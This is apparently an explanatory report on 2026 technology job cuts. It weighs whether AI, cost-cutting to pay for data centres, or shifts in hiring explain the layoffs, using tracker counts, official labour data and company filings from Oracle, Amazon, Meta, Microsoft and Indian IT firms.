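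Official data also show that tech was the exception, as in Challenger's data. In the year to March 2026, the monthly layoff rate in the information sector rose from 1.3% to 2.4%, the largest increase of any sector, according to *March JOLTS Shows Tech Layoffs Up 5x As Retail Openings Surge 58%* (Allerson, 2026). The "5x" in the headline is an exaggeration, since the rate less than doubled. The information sector also includes broadcasters and publishers, so it doesn't correspond exactly to tech. In October, layoffs in the sector rose by 25,000 from the month before, while layoffs in transportation, warehousing and utilities fell by 36,000.

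US employers were also adding jobs overall, averaging 86,000 a month in 2026 compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Unemployment in October was 4.1%. In Wallstreetcn's *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低*, 李 (2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 197,000 in the last full week of September. By early December, new claims were at their lowest since the 1960s, according to Horsley and Martin (2026) in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added*. That headline predates the Labor Department's own figures for November, which forecasters expected to show a gain of 80,000 to 85,000 jobs.

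People who lose their jobs can struggle to find work even when layoffs are low. CME Group called the economy "low hire, low fire" in July. The investment company Vanguard had warned in late 2025 that job cuts were riskier in such a market than in 2022, when other industries quickly hired workers laid off by tech companies.

Challenger's count of hiring plans is little help in judging how far this has changed. Announced hires were up 37% on 2025 at the end of August, 3% at the end of September and 36% at the end of November. The swings come from seasonal jobs, mostly for the Christmas shopping period. Seasonal jobs made up three-quarters of the hires announced through November 2025. September's 90,787 planned hires were the fewest for that month since 2011, but retailers and others announced more in October. Announced hires are also a tiny share of the more than 5 million people employers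 hire in a typical month.

The same check is harder to make for the rest of the world. India's official labour force survey measures employment and unemployment but not layoffs. Several European countries publish redundancy figures, but their legal definitions and reporting thresholds differ, so their sum would not be comparable with the American total.

### How large 176,000 is

The 176,000 cuts are few compared with ordinary job turnover. At October's rate, American employers lay off or discharge that many people every three and a half days. They laid off or discharged roughly 15 million people over the first nine months of 2026, so 176,000 equals little more than 1% of the US total alone, and a smaller share of job losses worldwide.

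Madhyamam's figure of 176,000 cannot be close to a complete worldwide total for every sector, because Challenger counted 573,195 announced cuts in the United States alone over the same nine months. The figure is much closer to Challenger's count of tech cuts, which stood at about 166,000 at the end of September. Technology was the one large sector in which both Challenger's count and the official data showed a clear rise.

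## The view that AI is the main cause

Job cuts rose in technology in 2026 and fell in most other industries, and software is the work that AI does best. People who see AI as the main cause rely heavily on this match. If a weak economy had caused the cuts, retailers and banks should have cut more jobs too, but in the United States they announced far fewer than in 2025.

Employers themselves also named AI as the reason for 142,393 US job cuts from January to November 2026, up 160% on the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles that count, holds a moderate version of this view. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), he called AI "still the story" behind the year's layoffs because investment in it was reshaping organisations. But he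 added that AI was shifting the labour market, "not dismantling it".

### How AI can lead to job cuts

AI usually takes over some of the tasks in a job rather than the whole job. The remaining tasks no longer fill the working week, so each employee can take on more work. If the employer has no use for the extra output, it can produce the same amount with fewer people.

Suppose a software company has 100 programmers who each finish 10 updates a month, or 1,000 in total. AI then takes over tasks that used to fill 20% of their hours. Each programmer can now finish 10 updates in 80% of a month, or 12.5 in a full month. If customers still want 1,000 updates a month, the company needs only 80 programmers and can cut 20 jobs.

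The result changes if customers want more. The number of programmers the company needs is the number of updates customers want divided by the number each programmer can finish:

| Updates wanted per month | Programmers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | −20 |
| 1,125 | 90 | −10 |
| 1,250 | 100 | none |
| 1,500 | 120 | +20 |

The company hires more programmers if demand grows faster than output per worker, and cuts jobs if demand grows more slowly. Demand depends partly on price. The company needs 25% more orders to keep all 100 jobs. If wages are its only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price of an update falls by 20%. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by only 10%, but the company still needs the same increase in orders. Job cuts are therefore most likely where customers would not buy much more at a lower price, or where wages are a small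 part of the price.

The saving also shrinks if people have to check what the AI produces. If checking takes up a quarter of the hours saved, the company needs 85 programmers instead of 80.

Some employers use the time AI saves for other work instead of cutting jobs. Andy Challenger told Human Resources Director about a large company that uses AI to answer employees' questions about the staff handbook and benefits. The company had other work for its human resources staff, who now have longer conversations with employees about their careers.

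### What AI could do on software work by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

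Employers made most of the year's AI-attributed cuts when the available models were weaker than these. If the time horizon followed the same trend all year, it would have been eight or nine hours in May, when those cuts peaked, which is still a full day of a programmer's work.

The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A programmer who mostly writes code to a clear specification is therefore easier to replace than one who decides what to build.

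Test results may also overstate what AI can do inside a company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

If Naam is right, few employers could give AI a three-day project and expect usable results. But AI could still save a programmer 20% of the week by helping with dozens of tasks that take a few minutes each. Naam's comparison is therefore a stronger argument against AI replacing whole jobs than against AI letting smaller teams do the same work.

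### How many cuts employers attributed to AI

AI was the leading reason for job cuts in Challenger's count every month from March to July, but its share fell from 33% in July to 7% in August. The monthly numbers come from Challenger's reports and from coverage of them, including Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) for March, CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* for April, CME Group for May and Blumenfeld for June. The figures for September and for January and February come from subtracting the other months from the running totals.

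| Month (2026) | AI-attributed cuts in the US | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers made 71% of the year's AI-attributed cuts in the five months from March to July. These cuts were even more concentrated in 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 for the full year, with only 142 in December. Fortune reported 31,039 in October, more than half of the year's total.

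AI-attributed cuts fell by 97% between May and October 2026, even though AI models were improving. The monthly count therefore doesn't measure how much work AI can take over. It depends mostly on when a few large employers announce their plans, so neither the peak in May nor the low counts in autumn are strong evidence about AI's effect.

The rise in November came largely from outside technology. Tech companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason that month, so at least 14,000 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts were in other industries. In July, Andy Challenger had said that such cuts were limited outside tech. His firm had recorded only one case in health care, a Californian telehealth provider that cut 39 jobs in October 2025. By November, Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate had named AI among their reasons for cutting jobs.

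Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of the November figure. But the plan runs to 2030, so it mainly shows what the company expects AI and automation to do by then, and is weak evidence that AI has already replaced anyone there.

AI is the leading reason employers give, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the year's announced cuts. Its lead also depends on how Challenger divides up the other reasons. Through July, employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI, 90,075 to market and economic conditions and 34,702 to cost-cutting. If Challenger combined the last two, the total would be 124,777 and AI would rank second. Employers' statements therefore don't support the claim that AI is the main cause of US job cuts as a whole.

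### Why AI's share is higher on some trackers

RationalFX linked about 20% of job cuts to AI in its March count, and TradingPlatforms linked 56% (91,215 of 163,427) in its August count. The share was 22% through August in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). If the 176,000 cuts in the Indian reports were all in tech, as seems likely, AI would account for about 35,000 of them at RationalFX's share and about 98,000 at TradingPlatforms'.

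Challenger's share is lower than TradingPlatforms' partly because it covers every industry, including many where employers rarely mention AI. Through August, Challenger recorded 116,175 AI-attributed cuts across all industries and 155,126 cuts in tech. If all the AI-attributed cuts had been in tech, they would have made up 75% of that sector's total. Some were in other industries, so the real share was lower, but it could easily have been close to TradingPlatforms' 56%. The case for AI as the main cause is therefore much stronger for tech than for the whole economy.

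Timing is a better explanation than choice of industry for the difference between RationalFX and TradingPlatforms, because both count only tech. RationalFX published its figure in March, just as AI-attributed cuts were starting to climb. In Challenger's data, AI's share of all cuts rose from 8% in January and February to 31% between March and July.

Timing may not explain the whole difference, though. RationalFX's early count was 45,363 cuts, with about 20%, or 9,000, linked to AI. For TradingPlatforms' August figures to be consistent with that, AI would have to account for about 70% of the tech cuts in between. That is possible, since several large tech companies cited AI during that period, but TradingPlatforms may also have been more willing to link a cut to AI.

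The trackers also use different rules to decide what caused a cut. Challenger assigns each cut a single reason, so its counts for each reason add up to the total. If an employer mentions both AI and weak sales, Challenger has to choose one. RationalFX and TradingPlatforms ask whether AI played a part, which is an easier test to meet because a cut can have several causes. Roger Lee's AI page on Layoffs.fyi is broader still, since it includes cuts companies made to pay for AI investment.

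Two cases from July show how Challenger makes these decisions. The payments company Visa announced that it would cut 7% of its staff as part of an efficiency drive in which it said AI would reshape work. Challenger attributed those cuts to AI. In the same month Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nurses' jobs after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses had worked in utilisation review, checking whether a patient's treatment is necessary and whether insurance will cover it. Their union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called that description misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but Montefiore had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger recorded the cuts as "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

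That category contained 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only the 12 Montefiore nurses in the first seven months of 2026. If Challenger had counted all of these as AI cuts, the increase in AI-attributed cuts from 2025 to November 2026 would be about 90% instead of 160%. Part of the rise may therefore come from employers openly naming AI in 2026 when they would only have hinted at it a year earlier.

### Whether employers' stated reasons are good evidence

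Critics of the AI explanation point out that blaming AI can make managers look good. A company that hired too many people, or is losing customers, can present its layoffs as a sign that it is adopting new technology, and investors may reward it for doing so. Outsiders can rarely check the claim, and Challenger does not try to, since its count records only the reasons employers give.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. This is a good reason to doubt the broadest claims about AI, but a particular company that attributes its cuts to AI may still be telling the truth, because an employer could replace several hundred people with AI without visibly changing national employment.

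Companies can also have reasons to play down AI's role. Andy Challenger said that citing AI may please investors but can drive away current and future employees. He expected companies to become more careful about what they say as governments begin to regulate AI, which would make its effect on jobs harder to track. Montefiore's new contract with the nurses' union requires the hospital to meet union leaders if it replaces staff with AI. This gave the hospital a reason to avoid calling the software AI and the union a reason to call it that.

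The number of cuts attributed to AI could therefore be too high or too low, and it isn't obvious which error is larger. Andy Challenger thought companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it". If he was right, companies probably overstated AI's role more than they understated it in 2026, at least in industries where investors were enthusiastic about AI and unions were weak.

The stated reason for cuts can also change quickly within an industry. In August, employers across all industries attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI, so at least 6,500 of that month's 10,057 consumer products cuts, many of them at Procter & Gamble, must have had another stated reason. Three months later, Procter & Gamble named AI in its plan for 2030. The November plan may have depended more on AI than the August cuts did, or the company may have described similar cuts differently. It is impossible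 to tell which from Challenger's count.

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut about 4,000 jobs and is one of the best-known examples for this view. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, lists it with Snap and Atlassian among the tech companies that announced large layoffs because of AI. Cuts this large are hard to dismiss as a public relations exercise, because a company that gets rid of 4,000 people it still needs will soon have trouble running its business. But they don't prove that AI is doing those people's work, since a company that had hired too many people could also lose thousands of them without producing less.

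Better evidence would come from a company that could say which tasks AI had taken over and show that it was producing as much with fewer people. Magrini thinks employers should start with a specific problem, decide how to measure success and compare the results with the old way of working. Human Resources Director says a plan that doesn't identify the work it will change looks a lot like ordinary cost-cutting.

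By this standard, Visa's 7% reduction is weak evidence for the AI explanation, because an efficiency drive could affect almost any job. Procter & Gamble was a little more specific, since it named the part of its workforce that would shrink. The Montefiore case is the most specific, with 12 identifiable jobs, a known task and a named software supplier, but it is the one Challenger did not count as AI.

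## The view that companies are cutting costs and paying for AI investment

Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together cut nearly 50,000 jobs, but only Oracle said in writing that adopting AI had reduced its workforce. Amazon cited bureaucracy, Meta wanted to offset the cost of its investments, and Microsoft denied that AI was replacing the people it let go.

People who think the cuts are really about money make three separate claims, which news coverage often combines. They say companies are letting go of people they should not have hired during the pandemic, removing layers of management, and moving money from wages to data centres.

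### Over-hiring, management layers and data centres

Demand for online services jumped in 2020 and 2021, and tech companies hired quickly to meet it. The trade group CompTIA estimates that US tech employment grew from 8.7 million in 2020 to 9.6 million in 2023 and has been flat since. The estimate comes from an Investor's Business Daily article reproduced under IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks tech executives would rather credit AI with efficiency than "admit that they overhired".

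Over-hiring explains the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 better than those of 2026. Meta had 86,482 employees at the end of 2022, nearly double its 2019 level, and cut 22% of them in 2023, leaving about 67,500. By March 2026 it had 77,986. The 8,000 jobs it cut in 2026 are fewer than the roughly 10,500 it had added since the end of 2023, so if Meta over-hired, it did so again after the pandemic.

Seth Robinson of CompTIA thinks the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises fit the timing of weak tech hiring better than AI does, because hiring has been weak since 2023, when few companies were ready to use AI. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which gives companies a reason to cut costs whether or not they have too many staff.

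When a company removes management layers, each remaining manager supervises more people and fewer managers have to approve a decision. Companies were doing this before 2026. In July 2025, the head of Microsoft's Xbox division told staff that the division would remove layers of management to become more agile, according to Fortune (2025). The claim is hard to test because companies rarely publish how many of the people they lay off are managers.

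If companies are moving money from wages to data centres, AI is causing job cuts without doing anyone's work. Companies fund capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, from the same cash as wages, plus whatever they can borrow or raise by selling shares. When AI makes data centres look more profitable, managers want to build more of them, and they can find some of the money by employing fewer people, even if no AI model can do those people's work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described this trade-off to employees in April 2026. He said that people and computing were the company's two main costs, and that investing more in one leaves "less capital to basically allocate to the other".

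If AI were replacing workers, programmers and customer support staff should be among the first to lose their jobs, because AI does many of their tasks well. A company that needs cash would instead cut wherever its managers expect the lowest return.

### Oracle

Oracle's workforce fell 13%, from about 162,000 employees at the end of May 2025 to 141,000 a year later, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). This is a net change, so the number of layoffs could be higher or lower. The higher tracker counts, about 25,000 and 30,000, are estimates of the layoffs themselves, most of which came in March and April 2026.

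Oracle began another round of layoffs on 14 September. It has not said how many people the round affected, but it had just added $700 million to the cost of its restructuring plan, bringing the total to about $2.8 billion, according to SmarterArticles' *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026).

Supporters of both explanations can find evidence in Oracle's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). The company attributes its workforce changes to new management, products and strategies, performance issues and acquisitions, among other things. It also says that adopting AI has led to "reductions to our workforce" and may lead to more. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) called this the most candid admission yet that AI was replacing jobs at scale. However, the statement comes from the risk factors section, where companies list things that could harm the business, and Oracle doesn't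 say how many of the reductions were due to AI.

Oracle also says in the report that most of the restructuring was meant to support its shift to cloud services, and that investments in areas including cloud infrastructure offset some of the savings. Oracle thus comes close to saying directly that it moved money from wages to data centres.

Oracle needed cash because its capital spending rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, while its operations brought in $32 billion. It borrowed $43 billion during the year by issuing notes. By early March, worries about its borrowing had helped push its shares down about 20% since January, according to Fortune (2026). Several US banks had reportedly raised the cost of loans for its data centres or stopped financing some of them, according to The Next Web (2026).

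Oracle's spending by department also fits a shortage of cash better than the replacement of workers by AI. In the three months to the end of August 2026, sales and marketing costs were 12% lower than a year earlier. Research and development costs, which include many of the programmers' salaries, fell by less than 4%.

### Amazon

Amazon announced about 16,000 corporate job cuts on 28 January 2026, bringing its total since October 2025 to around 30,000. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told employees in a message that the company was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy" (Amazon, 2026). She did not mention AI or the cost of data centres, and said Amazon would keep hiring in areas critical to its future.

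Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest company to target managers. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) reported that Amazon did not say which business units the cuts would affect. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 16,000 were managers.

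Amazon's job cuts also have other explanations. DW noted that the company had recruited heavily during the pandemic, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in summer 2025 that AI and automation would reduce its corporate workforce.

Amazon's January cuts were about 1% of its 1.5 million employees, most of whom work in warehouses. Mullick (2026), in *Major layoffs of 2026*, puts them at roughly 10% of its corporate workforce, but that share seems to include all 30,000 cuts since October. The January round was probably about 5%.

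### Meta

Meta told employees on 23 April that it would lay off 10% of its staff, about 8,000 people, on 20 May. It also closed 6,000 vacancies. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, wrote that the cuts would make the company more efficient and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Fortune (2026) took "other investments" to mean AI spending.

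Of the four companies, Meta provided the clearest support for the claim about data centres. Six days after the announcement, it raised its capital spending forecast for 2026 by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. It left its forecast for total expenses unchanged despite the layoffs, so investors had no reason to expect the savings to increase profit.

Two days before the layoffs, Meta also reassigned 7,000 employees to new groups working on AI products, in what Gale described as a "flatter" structure with "smaller teams", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). The reorganisation therefore removed management layers, reduced spending on wages and paid for AI.

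### Microsoft

Microsoft eliminated about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, on 6 July. Coleman, the company's chief people officer, wrote in *The latest in our company transformation* that these roles were "not being replaced by AI", though she added that AI could now automate some of the tasks employees do every day.

Most of Microsoft's cuts were in its commercial and Xbox divisions. The company had bought the games company Activision Blizzard for $75 billion three years earlier. Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC, thought tech companies like Microsoft were moving from one risky investment to the next, correcting earlier over-hiring and freeing up capital for AI. A retreat from games is much easier to explain by managers expecting higher returns elsewhere than by what AI can do.

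Microsoft also reduced its staff through voluntary retirement, which a list of layoffs can miss. In April it made the offer to US employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. About 8,750 people were eligible, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), and Coleman wrote that more than 30% accepted. That is at least 2,600 departures, more than half as many as in the July layoffs.

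Microsoft's workforce had not shrunk overall in the two years before it cut 4,800 jobs in July 2026. It had 228,000 employees in June 2024 and eliminated more than 15,000 jobs in 2025, according to The Next Web. If the 4,800 jobs were 2.1% of its workforce, it still had about 229,000 employees just before the July cuts, so it must have hired about as many people as it lost.

### How much of the total comes from four companies

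A July analysis by the Financial Times found close to 140,000 US tech job cuts since January. Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made nearly 50,000 of them, which is more than a third of the total and about 6% of the four companies' combined corporate workforce. Their share of the cuts is approximate because the newspaper probably counted Oracle's headcount loss as 21,000, a figure that includes staff outside the United States and departures from 2025. The cuts described above add up to 49,800 if that figure is used.

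50,000 cuts would be 28% of the 176,000 in the Indian reports. A broader selection of large companies accounts for an even larger share. Usim (2026) reported in *AI reshapes big tech as over 76,000 jobs disappear in 2026* that the world's biggest tech companies had cut more than 76,000 jobs by the end of July, nearly half of TradingPlatforms' total for the same month.

A single large entry can affect the comparison with 2025, as with Dell. On about 22 June, Layoffs.fyi had 119,800 job cuts at 196 companies, according to Asianet Newsable. By 2 September it had added 93 companies but only about 3,500 cuts. That is fewer than Microsoft cut in its July round, so Roger Lee must have lowered at least one large entry over the summer.

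Oracle's figure is the most likely to have been revised down, because its annual report came out on 22 June and implied fewer cuts than some earlier estimates. If Lee listed 30,000 Oracle cuts until then and 21,000 afterwards, that change alone removed 9,000 from the total, and without it Layoffs.fyi would have passed its 2025 total in early July instead of at the start of September.

### Whether payroll savings could pay for data centres

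Job cuts save far too little to pay for the data centres. Suppose each corporate employee costs $300,000 a year in pay, shares, benefits and office space. That is high for many jobs, but Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, estimated that Meta's cuts could save $3 billion a year, which implies $375,000 per employee. Fortune reported the spending plans below in October 2026.

| Company | Jobs cut | Saving per year | Capital spending plan for 2026 | Saving as share of plan |
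|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16,000 | $4.8 billion | about $220 billion | 2.2% |
| Meta | 8,000 | $2.4 billion | up to $145 billion | 1.7% |
| Microsoft | 4,800 | $1.4 billion | about $170 billion | 0.8% |
| All three | 28,800 | $8.6 billion | $535 billion | 1.6% |

The three companies spend $8.6 billion on capital projects in about six days. Counting Meta's 6,000 closed vacancies and Microsoft's 2,600 retirements would raise the saving from the table's 1.6% of planned capital spending to only 2.1%. Doubling the cost per employee would instead raise it to 3.2%. Even if Meta dismissed all of its nearly 78,000 employees, it would save about $23 billion, or 16% of its planned capital spending.

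Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend up to $205 billion, more than Meta or Microsoft, but it is not among the four companies with the nearly 50,000 cuts. A company can evidently spend heavily on AI without layoffs on that scale.

Oracle needs a separate calculation because its staff cost less and about two-thirds of them work outside the United States. SmarterArticles multiplied the 21,000 lost jobs by the company's median pay of $94,740 and got about $2 billion a year, or 3.6% of Oracle's capital spending in fiscal 2026.

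The investment bank TD Cowen estimated a much higher figure, $8 billion to $10 billion in extra cash flow. That is hard to reconcile with Oracle's accounts. Oracle's entire research and development budget was $10.3 billion, which paid for 43,000 employees and their equipment, or about $240,000 per person. Even with 30,000 job cuts, TD Cowen's estimate requires saving at least $267,000 per job. The estimate may include savings other than wages, or cover more than one year.

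But free cash flow, which is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending, may be a better comparison than capital spending itself. Companies pay for most capital spending with money from customers, lenders and shareholders, and managers also have to watch how much cash is left. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, so a saving of $4.8 billion would be four times what remained. At the end of April, analysts expected Meta's to fall from $44 billion in 2025 to $2.3 billion in 2026, which is less than Mahaney's estimate of its savings.

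For Oracle, the saving matters mainly because of its debt. The $43 billion of notes it issued in fiscal 2026 cost about $2.4 billion a year in interest, at the rates given in its annual report. A payroll saving of $2 billion would cover most of that. In July the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to one step above speculative grade, citing weak cash flow and uncertain returns from AI. Oracle therefore had good reason to show lenders that it was controlling costs.

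The savings also take time. Oracle's restructuring cost $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026, including severance pay, and that total offsets most of the first year's savings. In the quarter to the end of August, Oracle spent $342 million less on sales, research and administration than a year earlier, but its interest costs were $505 million higher.

Payroll savings therefore can't explain how companies pay for their data centres, but heavy spending on AI can explain why they look for smaller savings elsewhere. The pressure to save was probably strongest at Oracle, which was already spending more cash than it brought in.

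### How investors reacted

Shares of tech companies that cut jobs in 2026 generally lagged the stock market afterwards, especially when the companies blamed AI. 叶's *为AI投资腾资金？* reports a Financial Times analysis of share prices over the 30 trading days after layoff announcements. Companies that attributed the cuts to AI lagged the Nasdaq, a US stock index with many tech companies, by nearly 10%, while those that gave other reasons lagged it by about 4%.

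The result counts against the idea that blaming AI reliably raises a company's share price, but it doesn't show that investors punished companies for mentioning AI. Software companies that are losing business to AI may be especially likely to cite it, and their shares might have fallen anyway. 叶 says that Amazon, Microsoft and other large tech companies were trying to avoid a bad reaction from investors when they said AI was not the deciding factor in their cuts. If so, Coleman's denial is no more neutral than a claim that AI did replace people.

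Block is the main exception. Its shares rose more than 20% after it announced its job cuts on 26 February, and they were still well above their earlier level at the end of April. But Block published its quarterly results on the same day, so the layoffs may not account for the whole rise. Pinterest's shares fell in January after it announced AI-focused layoffs. Analysts at RBC Capital said investors had seen those layoffs as a sign of weak revenue to come.

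Investors in the largest companies reacted coolly. Microsoft's shares fell nearly 4% on the day employees learned of the retirement offer, according to Entrepreneur's *For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement*. Oracle's shares fell 5% on 22 June, the day it filed its annual report. But it seems to have filed after the market closed, so only a further 2% fall in evening trading could have been a response.

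Meta offers the best comparison because its layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 helped start a large rally in its shares. When it announced more cuts in April 2026, the shares slipped that day and fell further after Meta raised its capital spending forecast. Mahaney expected the company to reinvest the savings. Investors gain less from a lower wage bill if the money goes to data centres, which may explain why they reacted less favourably to the 2026 cuts.

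### The reply that AI made the cuts possible

Those who attribute the cuts to AI argue that the cost explanation doesn't account for how companies still get their work done with fewer people. Meta's revenue fell 1% in 2022, when its first mass layoffs began, but analysts expected it to grow 25% in 2026. A company growing that fast would normally need more staff. Zuckerberg told investors in April that one or two people were building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months.

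On this view, companies wanted to cut jobs in 2026 because they needed cash, and they thought AI would make the cuts possible. A company could be right about its need for cash but wrong about what AI would let it do.

Oracle's revenue grew 17% in fiscal 2026 while its workforce shrank 13%, so revenue per employee rose by about 35%, from $354,000 to $478,000. This seems to support the reply, but most of the growth came from renting out computing power, which depends much more on data centres than on staff, so revenue per employee would have risen even if nobody had worked faster.

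Oracle's services business is a fairer test, because it mostly sells its employees' time and expertise. Its revenue grew 10% while its costs fell 1%. Spending on employees fell by $54 million and spending on outside contractors rose by $37 million, so total spending on labour fell by $17 million. Higher revenue with slightly lower labour spending is consistent with the reply, but higher prices or busier consultants could have had the same effect, and most of the layoffs came too late in the year to affect the result much.

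Salesforce gave a more specific explanation when it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in February. The software company said AI had reduced the number of customer support cases, so it no longer needed to replace some of the support engineers who left, according to Mullick. None of the four larger companies named both a task and a change in the amount of work when announcing their cuts. But Salesforce also cut jobs in marketing, product management and the team behind its own AI product, which fewer support cases would not explain.

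## The view that companies are changing which roles they hire for

Layoff trackers record job cuts but not hiring. TCS, India's largest IT services company, decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people. It also expects to recruit about 25,000 graduates in the financial year to March 2027, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

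WION argued that companies were closing some roles and opening others. If that is right, a company's headcount may barely change while its mix of jobs changes a lot.

### Which roles are shrinking and growing

Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that hiring in India for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles was growing by about 16% a year in October 2026, while overall IT hiring had fallen 3%. She said companies were laying off more people than they were hiring as replacements, especially among staff with 5 to 12 years' experience. The shrinking roles were in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and basic technical support, where AI is reducing the need for routine work.

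Total hiring fell, so the growing roles have not made up for the shrinking ones. Sharma did not give the growing roles' share of all hiring. If they accounted for 20 of every 100 hires a year ago, they would now account for about 23 of 97, and hires in all other roles would have dropped from 80 to 74. Growth in the first group would then have offset only about half of the loss in the second.

One of the new roles is the forward-deployed engineer, who works inside a client's business to get AI into use there. TCS plans a team of up to 8,900 and Infosys one of about 6,000 over the next few years, according to Business Standard's *Wipro's AI push deliver productivity gains equal to 20,000 workers* (2026). The two teams combined would still have fewer people than TCS alone decided to lay off in 2025. The companies may also fill many of these posts by retraining existing staff. Rediff's *Wipro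 To Train 10,000 AI Specialists With Google Cloud* (2026) describes Wipro's plan for 10,000 AI-certified specialists, including 1,500 forward-deployed engineers, which is as much a training plan as a hiring plan.

The evidence on graduate hiring is mixed. In August, The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) described substantial cuts in entry-level IT jobs in India and attributed them to automation and over-hiring after the pandemic. HCLTech hired only 1,056 graduates between April and June, which fits that account, but it hired 6,136 between July and September, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

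If Indian IT companies are letting experienced testers go and recruiting graduates, they may be changing the age and cost of their staff as well as the roles. A graduate earns much less than someone with ten years' experience, so the change lowers the wage bill even if the number of employees stays the same. Hiring data alone can't show whether companies are doing this to save money or because they need new skills.

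### Wipro's fall of 6,716

Sandhya Arun, Wipro's chief technology officer, said in September that AI had raised productivity by the equivalent of 20,000 employees, or about 8% of the company's workforce. She said Wipro had moved the affected employees to other work. An engineer might now manage a group of AI agents, join another project or train for a different role, she said, and this "doesn't necessarily mean person-to-person replacement by an agent".

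A month later, Wipro reported that its workforce had fallen by 6,716 between July and September, to 236,328 (Andhrajyothy, *స్వల్పంగా తగ్గిన విప్రో లాభం*, 2026). In *The AI Casualty Ledger*, Tripathi (2026) presented the two numbers together as a sign of AI's damage, but noted that resignations, transfers, delayed hiring and ordinary restructuring can also reduce headcount.

Resignations alone could account for the whole fall. In the year to March 2026, 13.8% of Wipro's staff left voluntarily, or about 8,400 people a quarter, according to Business Today's *Wipro adds 135 employees in Q4, attrition eases to 13.8%* (2026). If staff kept leaving at that rate and Wipro laid nobody off, the changes in its headcount show roughly how many people it hired. The June figure comes from People Matters' *Wipro adds 888 employees, attrition stays below 14%*.

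| Quarter (2026) | Change in Wipro's headcount | Estimated resignations | Implied hires if there were no layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | +135 | 8,400 | 8,500 |
| April to June | +888 | 8,400 | 9,300 |
| July to September | −6,716 | 8,400 | 1,700 |

Without layoffs, Wipro would have had to cut its hiring by about 80% from one quarter to the next. A company can make such a sudden cut by leaving vacancies open. If hiring fell by less, Wipro must also have lost people through layoffs, a transfer of staff or a rise in resignations.

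Arun's account suggests how Wipro could have stopped hiring without running short of people. An employee who moves to another project fills a post that the company might otherwise have advertised. At 8,400 resignations a quarter, 20,000 redeployed employees could fill every vacancy for about seven months if they had the right skills. AI would then have reduced the number of jobs at Wipro without layoffs, and the people affected would be applicants the company didn't hire.

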